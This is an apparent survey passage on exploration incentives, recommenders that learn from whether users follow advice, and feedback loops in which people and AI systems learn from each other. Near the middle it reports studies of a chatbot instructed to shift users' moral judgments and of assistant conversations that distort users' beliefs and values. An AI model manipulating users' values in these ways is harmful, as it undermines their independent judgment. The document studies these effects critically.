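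Suppose a good drug is worth twice as much as the established one (g = 2, s = 1) and μ = 1. A greedy authority would stop testing when the probability that the new drug is good fell below s/g, or 50%. One that planned ahead would keep testing down to 33%, because a success now would improve its later choices. Ten authorities that cooperated would keep testing down to 8.3%, because all ten would benefit from a success.

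Ten self-interested authorities stop running trials when the probability that the new drug is good falls to 33%, just as a single authority would, so having more authorities doesn't increase the total number of trials. Below 33%, the authority that ran a trial would bear its full cost, and the benefit to that authority alone wouldn't cover that cost. If the authorities start at 50% and the drug is in fact good, they eventually abandon it half the time, compared with one time in eleven if they cooperated.

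Free-riding also slows the trials. In the only equilibrium where all authorities behave alike, each begins to divide its patients between the two drugs well before the stopping point. In this example, with two authorities, they start holding back when the probability falls below about 46%; with ten, they do so below about 49%. Keller and colleagues find that people do better by taking turns experimenting, and that sharing the burden more equally speeds up learning. If people switch roles ever more frequently, the total amount of experimentation can come close to the efficient amount, although it still takes too long.

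Experimentation can also encourage more experimentation. Bolton and Harris show that a person may try the risky option partly to produce results that will persuade others to try it later, because the first person can learn from those trials too. The effect is absent from the drug example because a single success settles the question, so the first person has nothing more to learn from others. Keller and Rady (2010) found in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* that the effect returns when a bad risky option also succeeds occasionally.

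In the drug example, even a single far-sighted authority wrongly gives up on a good drug half the time. A person could learn the truth by continuing, but if they value future benefits less than present ones, the attempt may not be worthwhile. This can be true even for people who live forever. Banihashem and colleagues remark in their 2026 paper that learning failures can't happen among such people, because each could eventually find the best option alone, but that argument overlooks this discounting.

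### Getting people to explore

A company that writes the answers itself can explore without persuading anyone, because it decides who gets a blunt one. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) describes a simple method of giving out both options at random until the evidence clearly favours one, then using only that one. Apart from constants and logarithms, its regret after T users is at most √T, or about 1,000 lost successes for a million users. If the length of the test phase is instead fixed in advance, whatever the early results, regret rises to about T^(2/3), or 10,000.

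When users choose for themselves which assistant to use or which film to watch, a company has to persuade them to try something new. It can pay them, for example through a discount, but the literature on incentivised exploration is about what the company can achieve by controlling only what users know.

**Withholding past results.** The company sees how earlier choices turned out, hides these results and sends each user only a recommendation. Kremer, Mansour and Perry introduced this approach in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014). Slivkins solves a case with two users. Suppose a warm assistant is worth either 20 or 80 points with equal probability, and an untested blunt one is worth 40 on average. The first user tries the warm assistant. If the company published the result, the second user would try the blunt assistant only when the warm one had scored 20, which is half the time.

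Instead, the company recommends the blunt assistant whenever the warm one scored 20, and just under half the time when it scored 80. A user who receives this recommendation can work out that there is about a two in three chance that the warm assistant scored 20, which makes it worth just under 40 points on average. Trying the blunt one is therefore in the user's interest, and the company gets it tested nearly 75% of the time instead of 50%.

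The user must not know how the warm assistant scored, but the argument assumes that they know the company's rule, so the company can publish it and doesn't have to lie. However, about a third of those who receive the recommendation give up an assistant worth 80 for one worth 40 on average, which they would have refused to do if they had seen the evidence. The other two-thirds gain 20 points each on average, which balances the loss. That trade-off seems reasonable for films, but not for medical advice unless people have agreed in advance to take part in an experiment.

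When results are noisy and users arrive one after another, the company can hide a few exploratory recommendations among many honest ones. Slivkins shows that users will comply if the share of exploratory recommendations is less than a third of the average benefit a user could get from seeing the company's data. If the company already knew the warm assistant's value in the example, this benefit would be 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so about one recommendation in thirty could be exploratory. The company learns more slowly than it could if users obeyed any recommendation, by a factor that depends on users' initial beliefs and can be very large.

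No recommendation can persuade users to try the untested option if they are certain that the tested one is better. If everyone knew that the warm assistant was worth at least 50 points and expected 40 from the blunt one, no result for the warm assistant could make the blunt one attractive. Compliance also depends on users reasoning correctly about probabilities and trusting the company to follow its published rule. A company that earned more from one option could recommend it for that reason, which would be hard to detect for users who saw only recommendations. Slivkins assumes that the company's interests largely match those of its users.

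Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, model a company that recommends a new product people won't try without encouragement. The company's best policy is to recommend the product to some users before it has any good news about it. It starts with very few of these recommendations, gradually makes more, and stops if it becomes too pessimistic about the product.

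An example shows why users go along with this, and why the company has to start slowly. Suppose a new assistant has a 30% chance of being good, and people will try it only if they think the chance is at least 50%. If it is good, there is a 20% chance that the company already knows. The company recommends the assistant to a small fraction of users until it knows the assistant is good, and then to everyone. As long as the fraction is no more than about 13%, a recommendation is based on knowledge often enough to be worth following. If the chance that the company already knows about a good assistant rises to 50%, the fraction can rise to about 27%.

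In this scheme, users must not know whether their recommendation is based on good news. At the start, those who receive one without good news are trying a product that has only a 26% chance of being good, about half the chance they require. Such recommendations are harder to defend than withholding results, because people usually take a recommendation to mean that someone has reason to think well of the product, and here the company may have none. If the company labelled these recommendations as experimental, users in the model would decline them.

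**Separate focus groups.** Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, propose showing users selected data from earlier users instead of giving them recommendations. They doubt that people will follow advice without supporting evidence, and note that people may dislike being singled out for an experiment. In their simplest design, the company divides early users into groups, and each member sees all the earlier choices and results from their own group only. Later users see the combined results of all the groups.

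Members of a group choose what looks best. Some groups have bad luck with one option and switch to the other, while other groups do the reverse, so together they test both. In the opening example, a quarter or more of the groups would settle on warm answers and most of the rest on blunt ones. Later users would then see a long record for each, with success rates close to 40% and 60%. The groups have to be independent, because if they all saw the same few early results, they might all make the same mistake.

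Members must not know what is happening in other groups. But the results they do see aren't slanted, because the company decides who will see whose results before there are any, so it can't pick out the good reviews of a product it wants to promote. Each person also sees everything that influenced the earlier choices in their record, so they can take the results at face value. A version of the paper revised in March 2026 makes this argument formally and emphasizes transparency more. The method still works if people are moderately optimistic or pessimistic, or have strong initial beliefs, provided they don't dismiss an option they have no data on.

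Early users choose with less information than they could have had. With a million users, the simplest design needs roughly 10,000 to 25,000 people in groups, times a constant that depends on the number of options. Its regret grows as T^(2/3), like that of a fixed test phase. A more complex design passes results through several layers of groups. Its regret grows as about √T, the best possible rate, and it shows everyone a substantial part of the full record.

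Focus groups are the easiest of the three mechanisms to justify. Nobody receives advice that the company would not give if it disclosed its evidence, and the company could assign people to groups at random so that everyone was equally likely to be an early user. But early users would still choose better with more information. If the choice could seriously harm them, the company should ask for their consent, as a doctor running a trial would.

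### When the system sees choices but not results

In these models, users can see how earlier choices turned out, and in the persuasion schemes the company can too. But many AI systems record only what people chose. In the opening example, such a system might record one request for a blunt answer followed by a million requests for warm ones. Counting each request as a vote would suggest that people greatly prefer warmth, even though the only evidence against bluntness was one failed answer.

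The number of trials is still useful. A system that counts them can detect that people have hardly tested bluntness and keep its estimate uncertain, even without data on how those tests went. It can then explore, but it needs some measure of results to learn from what it tries. Withholding results and over-recommending both fail without that measure, because the company has to know whether the warm assistant scored 20 or 80 before it can decide what to recommend. A recommender that records only whether people follow its advice has even less information.

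Banihashem and colleagues say it is crucial to their 2026 proofs that everyone can see all earlier results, although the number of trials and the average result for each option would be enough. What happens when people see only part of the record is an open question, even if each person chooses just once. Hiding results can sometimes help. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack find that when results are public, people stop experimenting at the point where a person acting alone would stop, even if a mediator helps them coordinate. When people see each other's choices but not the results, the possibility that someone still using the risky option has had a success can encourage others to continue.

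Focus groups depend least on whether the system sees results, as long as the members of each group can see one another's results. In the opening example, between a quarter and a third of independent groups would settle on warm answers and the rest on blunt ones. A system that saw only the final choice of each of 100 groups would therefore find a clear majority for blunt answers, and would almost always be right. Its effective sample size would be 100, whether the groups had twenty members or twenty thousand. If all those people had shared a single record, the effective sample size would be one, and the system would have at least a 25.6% chance of being wrong.

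## What a recommender can learn from people who follow its advice

A recommender with no data on how its users' choices turned out can still record whether they took its advice. Komiyama and Noda (2021), in *Deviation-Based Learning*, work out how much it can learn from that alone. In their example, a navigation app has data on today's traffic that drivers lack, but local drivers know the roads. Locals avoid a dangerous road, so it is often empty, and a naive app recommends it. When a local driver ignores the recommendation, the app can infer that something is wrong with the road before anyone has an accident there.

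In the model, users arrive one at a time and choose between two options. Option 2 always pays 0. Option 1 pays

$$x\theta + z$$

Here θ is a fixed number that every user knows and the recommender has to learn, such as how good or bad a certain kind of road is. The context, x, which both sides can see, measures how much θ matters for this user's trip. Only the recommender sees z, which stands for today's traffic. At the start, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Both x and z vary from user to user, each with a standard normal distribution. The recommender sends a message that depends on z, and the user picks the option with the higher expected payoff. The recommender sees the choice but never the payoff.

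The simplest rule, which Komiyama and Noda call the straightforward policy, is to recommend whichever option looks better if θ is at the midpoint of the range still consistent with past choices. For the first user the midpoint is 0, so the recommender suggests option 1 when z is positive and option 2 when it is negative. Suppose x = 1 and the recommendation is option 2. Negative values of z average −0.80, so the user will take option 1 anyway if θ is above 0.80. That deviation would narrow the range from [−1, 1] to [0.80, 1]. If the user obeys, the recommender rules out only the top tenth. Under this policy a deviation always cuts the range by more than half, while obedience cuts it by less than half and often not at all.

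### Why learning stalls

Suppose the range has narrowed to [0.3, 0.6] and the next user again has x = 1. The midpoint is 0.45, so the recommender suggests option 1 when z exceeds −0.45. On average, z is about 0.54 after that recommendation and −1.10 after the opposite one. A user told to choose option 1 expects it to yield θ + 0.54, which is positive for every θ in the range. A user told to choose option 2 expects option 1 to yield θ − 1.10, which is negative throughout the range. The user therefore follows either recommendation whatever θ is, so the recommender learns nothing about θ from the choice.

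This is an information cascade in which people defer to an adviser instead of a crowd, and they are right to defer. If θ is 0.6, a user with no advice would always take option 1 and get 0.6 on average. Following the recommender's slightly wrong advice raises that average to 0.765, and perfect knowledge of z would raise it to 0.769. The remaining error lowers each user's average by only 0.004, but it does so for every later user in the same position.

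Only an extreme context gets the recommender out of this. With the range at [0.3, 0.6], x has to be above about 3.1 or below −3.1, and the recommendation has to go against the option that θ favours. That happens to about one user in 6,500. If the range is half as wide, [0.375, 0.525], it happens to about one in 40 million. Komiyama and Noda prove a general bound for a range of width w, once w is small enough:

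$$P(\text{range narrows}) \le e^{-C/w}$$

C is a positive constant, so halving the width squares the bound. Once the range is roughly 1/log T wide, the bound implies that, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, none of the next T users will narrow it further. Each of those users loses on the order of 1/(log T)², so total regret is at least T divided by a power of log T, which is almost proportional to the number of users. In a simulation with a range 0.3 wide, none of the 10,000 trials narrowed the range.

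The lock-in here is mild as long as the recommender interprets the choices correctly, because the error is small and the recommender's own range shows how uncertain it still is. A company that treats obedience as approval can do much worse. Suppose a modelling mistake makes the recommender use an estimate of 0.45 when θ is −0.4. It would give users with x = 1 the wrong recommendation a third of the time, but they would all still follow it because it is better than no advice. Komiyama and Noda warn companies not to use the rate at which people follow recommendations as a performance indicator.

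### Adding an "undecided" message

Suppose the recommender now says "undecided" whenever it predicts that option 1 will pay within 0.1 of zero. With x = 1 and the range at [0.3, 0.6], this happens when z is between −0.55 and −0.35, which is about 7% of the time. A user who gets the message can infer that z, the part of the payoff they can't see, is about −0.45. They then take option 1 only if the part they know about makes up for that loss, which requires θ to be above about 0.45. Whichever option they choose, the recommender can halve its range for θ.

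As the range narrows, the recommender has to reserve "undecided" for closer calls. When the range and the cut-off both halve, the message becomes half as frequent, so the next halving takes about twice as many users. But the loss per user falls to a quarter, so each stage adds half as much to total regret as the one before, and the total stays below a constant however many users arrive. The formal proof needs only that an "undecided" message has some fixed chance of shrinking the range by at least a sixth.

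Komiyama and Noda simulated 10,000 users and averaged the results over 5,000 runs. The third message cut total regret by 99%, from 11.82 under the straightforward policy to 0.127, and made the final range about 400 times narrower. But 11.82 spread over 10,000 users is about 0.001 each, and the two options typically differ by about 1, so the straightforward policy was already close to perfect for an individual user. The third message matters far more to someone who wants to know θ or has a very large number of users.

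With two messages, choosing them to maximise the current user's payoff doesn't help (regret was 12.37), because once the range is narrow this nearly always reduces to the straightforward policy. The exploration-versus-exploitation policy instead starts by choosing the messages so that one of them leaves a user at the midpoint of the range indifferent between the two options. In the worked example, it recommends option 2 whenever z is below 0.62. That happens 73% of the time, and z then averages −0.45, so the user's choice halves the range. Learning is very fast, but a user with θ = 0.45 does no better with this advice than with none. Once the range is narrow enough, the recommender returns to ordinary recommendations. Regret grows with log T and averaged 3.23 in the simulation.

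Most of that regret falls on the early users, as in the schemes for inducing people to explore. The "undecided" message avoids this because the recommender sends it only when the options look nearly equal. In the worked example, a user who chooses wrongly after the message loses at most about 0.1. With the cut-off used in the simulation, users also lost less on average than under the two-message rule that is best for the current user, whatever the width of the range. A cut-off that was too generous could reverse this, since users would get the message even when one option was clearly better for them.

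Two messages are enough when a recommender aims to maximize viewing rather than give the best advice it can. *No-Regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users* (Feng, Tang and Xu, 2022) models a platform that knows how good each video is but sees only whether people watch what it recommends. The platform mixes weaker videos in with good ones and searches for the point where users would stop following its recommendations. When it knows how users rank the videos but not how strongly they feel, its regret grows only with log log T, and no policy with more messages can improve that rate. The search keeps users close to indifferent between following a recommendation and ignoring it, so their choices stay informative. Komiyama and Noda's recommender gives the best advice it can, which keeps users far from indifferent, so it needs a separate way to learn their preferences.

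### What the result assumes

The users in this model never make mistakes. If they instead followed the choice formula behind the Bradley–Terry model, with β = 1, a user with θ = 0.6 would take option 1 about 54% of the time after "undecided", and a user with θ = 0.3 about 46%. Telling the two apart with a 5% error rate would take roughly 480 answers instead of one. But when told to choose option 1, the same two users would do so 76% and 70% of the time. This difference is almost as large, so learning would no longer stall after ordinary recommendations. If users are ten times more consistent, more than 99% of them follow ordinary recommendations at either value of θ, while after "undecided", 82% of those with θ = 0.6 take option 1, compared with 18% of those with θ = 0.3. The "undecided" message is therefore most useful when people follow nearly all advice, and much less useful when they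 follow three-quarters of it for reasons that vary.

The update rule is also vulnerable to mistakes. It permanently discards part of the range after each informative choice, so one careless click can exclude the true θ. A practical version would have to make values less likely instead of ruling them out.

Users must also know the rule that turns z into a message. Someone who takes "undecided" to mean the recommender has no information will assume z averages zero and, with x = 1, will take option 1 whenever θ is positive. If θ is 0.35, the recommender will wrongly conclude that θ is above 0.45, and the user will probably get the worse option. The third message then produces the kind of lock-in it was supposed to prevent, with a narrower range and more confidence than before.

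A third message, "undecided," can also change how people react to the other two. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with help from an AI. For some of them, the AI twice gave the message "No advice available." On the last two decisions, people in this group who considered themselves financially expert accepted the AI's advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for self-rated experts who had always received advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with the withheld advice and 73.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI withheld advice at random, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to an "undecided" message that signalled a near-tie.

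The self-rated experts' refusals cast doubt on reading deviations from advice as signs of expert knowledge. When the AI always gave advice, these experts rejected most of it, although every recommendation was sound. Often they had already picked another option that was just as good, so refusing to switch wasn't a mistake. But a recommender using Komiyama and Noda's update rule would treat each refusal as evidence of a large error in its estimate. Komiyama and Noda assume the recommender can identify real experts and learn from them alone. A navigation app can do this by looking for people who often drive in the area.

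The bound on how rarely the range narrows depends on extreme contexts being very rare, as they are under a normal distribution. Komiyama and Noda note that it may fail if x has heavy tails. If x followed a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, the chance that a user narrows the range [0.3, 0.6] would be about one in 280, compared with one in 6,500 under a normal distribution. Halving the range would reduce the chance to about one in 3,700 under the Cauchy distribution and one in 40 million under the normal. If people regularly face decisions where θ matters enormously, their deviations may keep the recommender learning without a third message.

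Real recommenders also have to learn more than one number. With many parameters, computing the exact average of the remaining possibilities is generally intractable, but random sampling gives a reasonable approximation, and Komiyama and Noda expect their main conclusion to hold. Learning would still be slower, because each answer is only a yes or no. Halving the range of each of ten independent parameters takes at least ten answers on average.

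### Advice about values

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether to take a job nearer their parents. The assistant may know more about the pay and prospects (z), but only the user knows how much living near their parents is worth to them (θ). If the assistant gave an informative "undecided", the user would learn that the new job is worse on pay and prospects by about as much as the assistant guesses the move is worth to them. If they then take the job, they probably value the move more than the assistant guessed. The assistant would learn much less if it called every such decision personal, because users in the model who have no information about z choose according to the sign of xθ. Their choices then show only whether θ is positive or negative.

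Drivers can share one θ because a rockfall is bad for all of them, but people value living near their parents differently, so the assistant would have to learn each person's θ from that person's choices. If x = 1 and the cut-off shrinks in proportion to the range, narrowing the range for θ from [0.3, 0.6] to an eighth of that width would take an average of about 97 consultations per person. The assistant would also have to find out what the person did, which a chatbot often doesn't.

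When researchers check whether people followed an AI's advice, many say they did. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those given personal advice reported following it. The rate was 77.7% when the model had personal information about them and 73.6% when it didn't, so following the advice was only weak evidence that the model knew anything about the person. Even for high-stakes advice the rate was above 60%, but the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

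*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly. But judging an argument is a different skill from knowing one's own θ, and some users seem to rely on the AI to tell them their θ. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, though severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in a thousand of all conversations. Where value judgments were at risk, users often asked for moral verdicts and rarely pushed back. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average.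 A user who asks the assistant what to value has no independent θ to reveal, and answering "undecided" would leave them stuck instead of drawing out what they know.

People can like an adviser without agreeing with its recommendation. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers' answers to everyday dilemmas. When asked which adviser they would consult, people most often (40% of the time) chose the one that argued from their own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. An assistant that treated this choice as agreement with the recommendation could get their preference backwards, though some may really have favoured that option, since the questionnaire measured general values and not their view of each dilemma. Park and colleagues call acceptance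 of a model's judgment alone "an inconclusive signal of alignment".

Finally, θ has to stay fixed while the recommender is learning it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments. When it argued for leniency, their average immorality rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, it was 6.8. Ratings of scenarios discussed with a neutral chatbot didn't change significantly. The study is small, and ordinary assistants aren't instructed to persuade. But if ordinary advice also moves people's values towards the recommender's estimate, their choices after "undecided" will tend to confirm that estimate even if it was wrong at first.

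## Models in which people and an AI system learn from each other

The users in Komiyama and Noda's model already know θ, so the recommender can't change their beliefs about it. Outside the model, people usually pick up beliefs and tastes from an AI's output, and the AI then learns from those people. Four recent papers model this loop. They disagree on some basic questions, including whether an AI should learn from its users quickly or slowly.

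### Counting the same evidence twice

The simplest version has one AI and N − 1 users who never talk to each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) supposes that they are all trying to estimate the same number μ, such as how much more helpful blunt answers are than warm ones. At each step, every user makes one new measurement of μ with independent noise, perhaps by trying both kinds of answer on a problem. The user's private estimate is the plain average of these measurements. The user also has a combined belief, which mixes the private estimate with the AI's last report. The AI builds its reports from the users' combined beliefs.

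Each belief comes with a stated confidence, which is easiest to count in measurements: a confidence of 50 is what 50 independent measurements would justify. Someone pooling independent beliefs should add up the confidences and average the estimates in proportion to them. The users and the AI all do this, after a discount for trust. Users multiply the AI's stated confidence by λ₂, and the AI multiplies each user's by λ₁, so at λ = 0.2 a claim of 50 counts as 10. If the AI makes no measurements of its own, the confidences q develop as follows:

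$$q^{\text{user}}_{t+1} = (t+1) + \lambda_2\, q^{\text{AI}}_t, \qquad q^{\text{AI}}_{t+1} = (N-1)\,\lambda_1\, q^{\text{user}}_t$$

These beliefs aren't independent. The AI's report already contains what the user told it one step earlier, but the user adds the report to their own belief as if it came from somebody else. The AI then does the same with the user's new belief. Substituting one equation into the other shows that a user's confidence includes (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ times what it was two steps before. If that product is above 1, this feedback alone makes confidence grow.

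Qiu and colleagues show that the threshold is 1. Everyone's combined belief converges to μ at or below it and has zero probability of doing so above it. The printed theorem applies this result to the private estimate, which can't be right, because an average of independent measurements approaches μ whatever anyone else believes. The proof in the appendix establishes the result for the combined belief.

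With 100 users and one AI (N = 101) and both λs at 0.2, everyone discounts everyone else by 80%. The product is still 100 × 0.04 = 4, so confidence roughly quadruples every two steps, or doubles every step, while the real evidence grows by 100 measurements each step.

| Step | Measurements by one user | Measurements by all users | Confidence each user states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 500 | 33 |
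| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 906 |
| 15 | 15 | 1,500 | 36,403 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 932,060 |

For the first ten steps, users are less confident than their pooled measurements would justify. After that, they are far more confident than the evidence justifies. The loop also doubles the weight of early measurements more often than that of late ones. In the long run, the first two rounds supply 75% of the weight in everyone's belief and the first four supply 94%, however many rounds follow. If a faulty first release shifted every measurement in the first two rounds by one point, everyone's belief would remain shifted by three-quarters of a point permanently.

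Under the theorem, any miss counts as a failure, however small. With independent noise and 100 users, the early errors mostly cancel out. The final belief is about as accurate as an estimate from 250 to 330 independent measurements, so it typically misses μ by around 6% of the error in a single measurement. That would be fine for many purposes. A developer should worry more that nobody can revise the belief. By step 20, a user would need more than 900,000 contrary measurements to move even halfway to a new answer. The belief would therefore also stay wrong if all the early users shared an error or if μ later changed.

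This differs from an information cascade because each user's private signal still affects the belief they report, though by less and less. The error is the one that Eyster and Rabin's naive herders make, except that here an AI passes the copied information between users. The error also explains why letting the AI make its own measurements leaves the threshold unchanged, and why only discounting for the overlap in information would help.

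### Does trust fall as the group grows?

The threshold depends on N, so if the λs stay fixed, a large enough group always locks in. With a million users, lock-in occurs if both λs exceed 0.001. Qiu and colleagues warn against this reading in a footnote, noting that people tend to scale down their trust as groups grow and that a poll of five million strangers may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends.

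How much this helps depends on how fast trust falls. If the AI reports its users' average confidence instead of the sum, λ₁ becomes 1/(N − 1), so N drops out and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI's reports more than its stated confidence warrants. An AI could also correct for correlation with the formula for effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.01, it would count a million users as about 100, and lock-in would begin at λ₂ = 0.01, which is still low but no longer falls as more people join.

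So the result depends heavily on how an AI's apparent confidence grows with the number of people it learns from. A system that adds up votes as if they were independent uses the worst possible rule. It's harder to tell which rule describes a chatbot, because it doesn't tell people how many measurements its answer rests on, and they probably react to its tone.

Average trust can also hide the problem. An extension of the theorem lets trust differ between users and change slowly over time. The outcome then depends on the sum, over all users, of each user's trust in the AI multiplied by the AI's trust in that user. Two users who trust the AI completely, and whom it trusts completely, are enough to bring the sum to 2, and everyone else who listens to the AI would pick up their error.

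### One AI between two communities

People do talk to each other, of course, and they often talk mostly to people like themselves. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI to a standard model of such a network, the DeGroot model of 1974, in which people repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around them. Each person receives one private signal at the start, and no further evidence ever arrives. The AI is an aggregator: it combines people's beliefs into one output and returns it to them. Its output a and person i's belief pᵢ follow

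$$a(t+1) = \rho\, a(t) + (1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(t)$$

$$p_i(t+1) = (1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\, p_j(t) + \beta_i\, a(t)$$

Here αᵢ is person i's share of the training data, Tᵢⱼ is the attention person i pays to person j, and βᵢ is how much person i relies on the AI. The AI follows current beliefs closely when the parameter ρ is near 0 and hardly changes from one round to the next when ρ is near 1.

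Everyone ends up with the same belief. Since all the signals are equally good, the best possible consensus is their simple average, and the "learning gap" is the distance between the actual consensus and that average. The model has no measure of confidence that could grow without bound, as it does in the model by Qiu and colleagues. An error in the consensus is permanent because the model provides no later evidence to correct it.

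Suppose the majority community is twice the size of the minority, and links within a community are five times as likely as links across. If the majority's signals average 1 and the minority's average 0, the right answer is 0.667. Without an AI, people settle on 0.759, which is 0.092 too high, because members of the majority listen mostly to each other and members of the minority also listen a lot to the majority.

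Adding an AI that trains on both groups in proportion to their size and updates fast (ρ = 0.1) reduces the gap to 0.032 if everyone gives it half of their attention. But the gap rises to 0.130 if the minority relies on it heavily (β = 0.9) while the majority barely uses it (β = 0.05). The AI has learned from beliefs that already lean towards the majority, and the minority, whose independent information was scarce, defers to it.

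A developer could compensate by giving the majority less weight in training. In this example, the AI improves on having no AI only if the majority's share of the weight is below 55.5%. If instead the majority relies on the AI and the minority ignores it, the majority's share must be above 59.6%, so no single share works for both patterns. With very slow updating (ρ = 0.99), any share between 57.5% and 75.4% works for both. Such shares exist once ρ exceeds about 0.39.

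The paper's main theorem generalises this. A developer rarely knows exactly how segregated a society is or who relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that improve learning across a range of segregation levels and all patterns of reliance. They prove that there is a threshold for ρ such that a range of weights achieves this when updating is slower than the threshold, but essentially none do when it is faster.

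Favouring the minority isn't a safe default either. Suppose both groups rely on the AI equally. If the AI gives the majority more than 80% of the training weight in the two-to-one example, people always learn less well than they would without it, and the learning gap widens as segregation rises. If the AI gives the majority less than half the weight and people rely on it lightly, it helps at intermediate levels of segregation. At low levels it overcorrects, and at high levels the two groups talk too little for the majority's beliefs to balance the extra weight on the minority.

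Slow updating works so well because the AI's first output is a weighted average of the original signals, taken before people have had time to influence one another. With ρ = 0.99, the AI keeps repeating that average almost unchanged, and everyone gradually comes to agree with it. With training shares proportional to size, the gap falls to 0.009 even in the case where fast updating did harm. This advantage depends on the assumption that the earliest data are the best anyone will ever have.

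### One global AI or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with several local ones. Their model has two topics, and each community has first-hand knowledge of only one. For example, programmers know how well blunt answers work for code, and patients know how well they work for medical worries. Each local aggregator trains only on the community that knows its topic, and that community relies on it more than the other community does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators always improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI, and that replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one.

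In the same example as before, suppose the truth on both topics is 1 and people who know nothing about a topic start at 0. Without an AI, the consensus is 0.76 on the majority's topic and 0.24 on the minority's. Local aggregators with ρ = 0.5 raise these figures to 0.92 and 0.72 if people give half their attention to the aggregator for their own topic and a fifth to the other one. A global AI can't match both figures because it gives each community the same influence on both topics, so its two figures always add up to 1. If the consensus on the minority's topic were 0.72, the consensus on the majority's would be 0.28.

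The result depends mostly on two assumptions. First, people with no information about a topic hold a belief of exactly 0, which the AI averages in as if it were evidence, whereas a real survey could let them answer "don't know". Second, the global AI must use the same training weights for every topic. A single large AI system that learned to give more weight to programmers on code and to patients on medicine would count as local under this definition. The result is a good argument against pooling everyone's votes indiscriminately, but it provides little evidence about whether the world should have one AI company or twenty.

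### When outputs change what people want

In both of these models, people try to learn a fact. Preferences are different, because exposure can change them without anyone making a mistake. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) models a generator whose users pick the outputs they like best. The company trains the next version on those picks, while users' preferences drift towards whatever the generator produces.

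Let p(x) be the share of outputs that are of type x, and let r(x) measure how well x fits users' current preferences w. When users choose from a very large set of candidates, each round changes the generator and the preferences as follows:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\, p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{\tau r_t(x)}}{\sum_y p_t(y)\,e^{\tau r_t(y)}}$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,w_t + \delta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

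A fraction η of the training data comes from users' picks. The rest is reference data with a fixed distribution p_ref, unaffected by the generator's output. A larger τ means that users more reliably pick the candidate they prefer, and with only two candidates, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Users' preferences move towards φ̄, the average features of the new outputs, at rate δ.

In a simple case without reference data (η = 1), half the answers are initially warm and half blunt, and users like warmth slightly more, with r = 0.6 against 0.5. At τ = 5, each round multiplies the odds of a warm answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After ten rounds, 99.3% of answers are warm. Selection and retraining are enough to produce this result, even if users' preferences never change. If users' preferences also drift, they come to want what they get, which removes the evidence that anything went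 wrong.

The same could have happened with bluntness. Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, each type of output has an equilibrium in which the generator produces only that type and users' preferences match it perfectly. In any of these equilibria, an AI that checked its value estimate against current choices would find no error.

Their proof that such an equilibrium attracts nearby states is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes an item with an initial advantage, but for fully distinct items the proof requires that the winning item already makes up more than 87.5% of the output and that preferences are already close to it. The proof shows that a near-monopoly becomes a full one, but not which item wins from a balanced start.

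The experiments start with an image generator that produces pictures in ten classes in roughly equal shares. A formula simulates users' choices by picking the pictures that fit a preference vector. When the vector initially favours only aeroplanes, their share rises from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds, and cats likewise take over when it initially favours them. These initial preferences are strong, so the experiments don't test whether a slight or accidental lead would also let one class take over.

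Faster drift can slow the collapse. When Wei and colleagues raised the drift rate δ from 0.01 to 0.3, aeroplanes took over more slowly. The simulated users first saw a balanced mix of pictures, which shifted their preferences towards balance before the growing number of aeroplanes shifted them back.

### How much reference data is enough?

With enough reference data, the picture changes completely. The paper proves that there is then one equilibrium, which the system reaches from any starting point. The proof needs the following condition:

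$$\eta\left[\,2e^{2\tau}\left(2+e^{2\tau}\right) + 4\tau e^{4\tau}\right] < 1$$

A generator that met this condition would learn almost nothing from its users. At the experiments' setting of τ = 5, η would have to be below about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, which allows one user-picked image for every 10.7 billion training images. The experiments train on 5,000 images per round, so the company could include one such image roughly every two million rounds. Even if users choose much less sharply, with τ = 1, the limit is one image in 357.

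The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Wei and colleagues say that their constants are worst-case. In their simulations with η = 0.1, about a billion times the limit, all ten classes stay near 10% whether the simulated users start out preferring aeroplanes or cats. With η = 0.5, aeroplanes level off at around half of the output.

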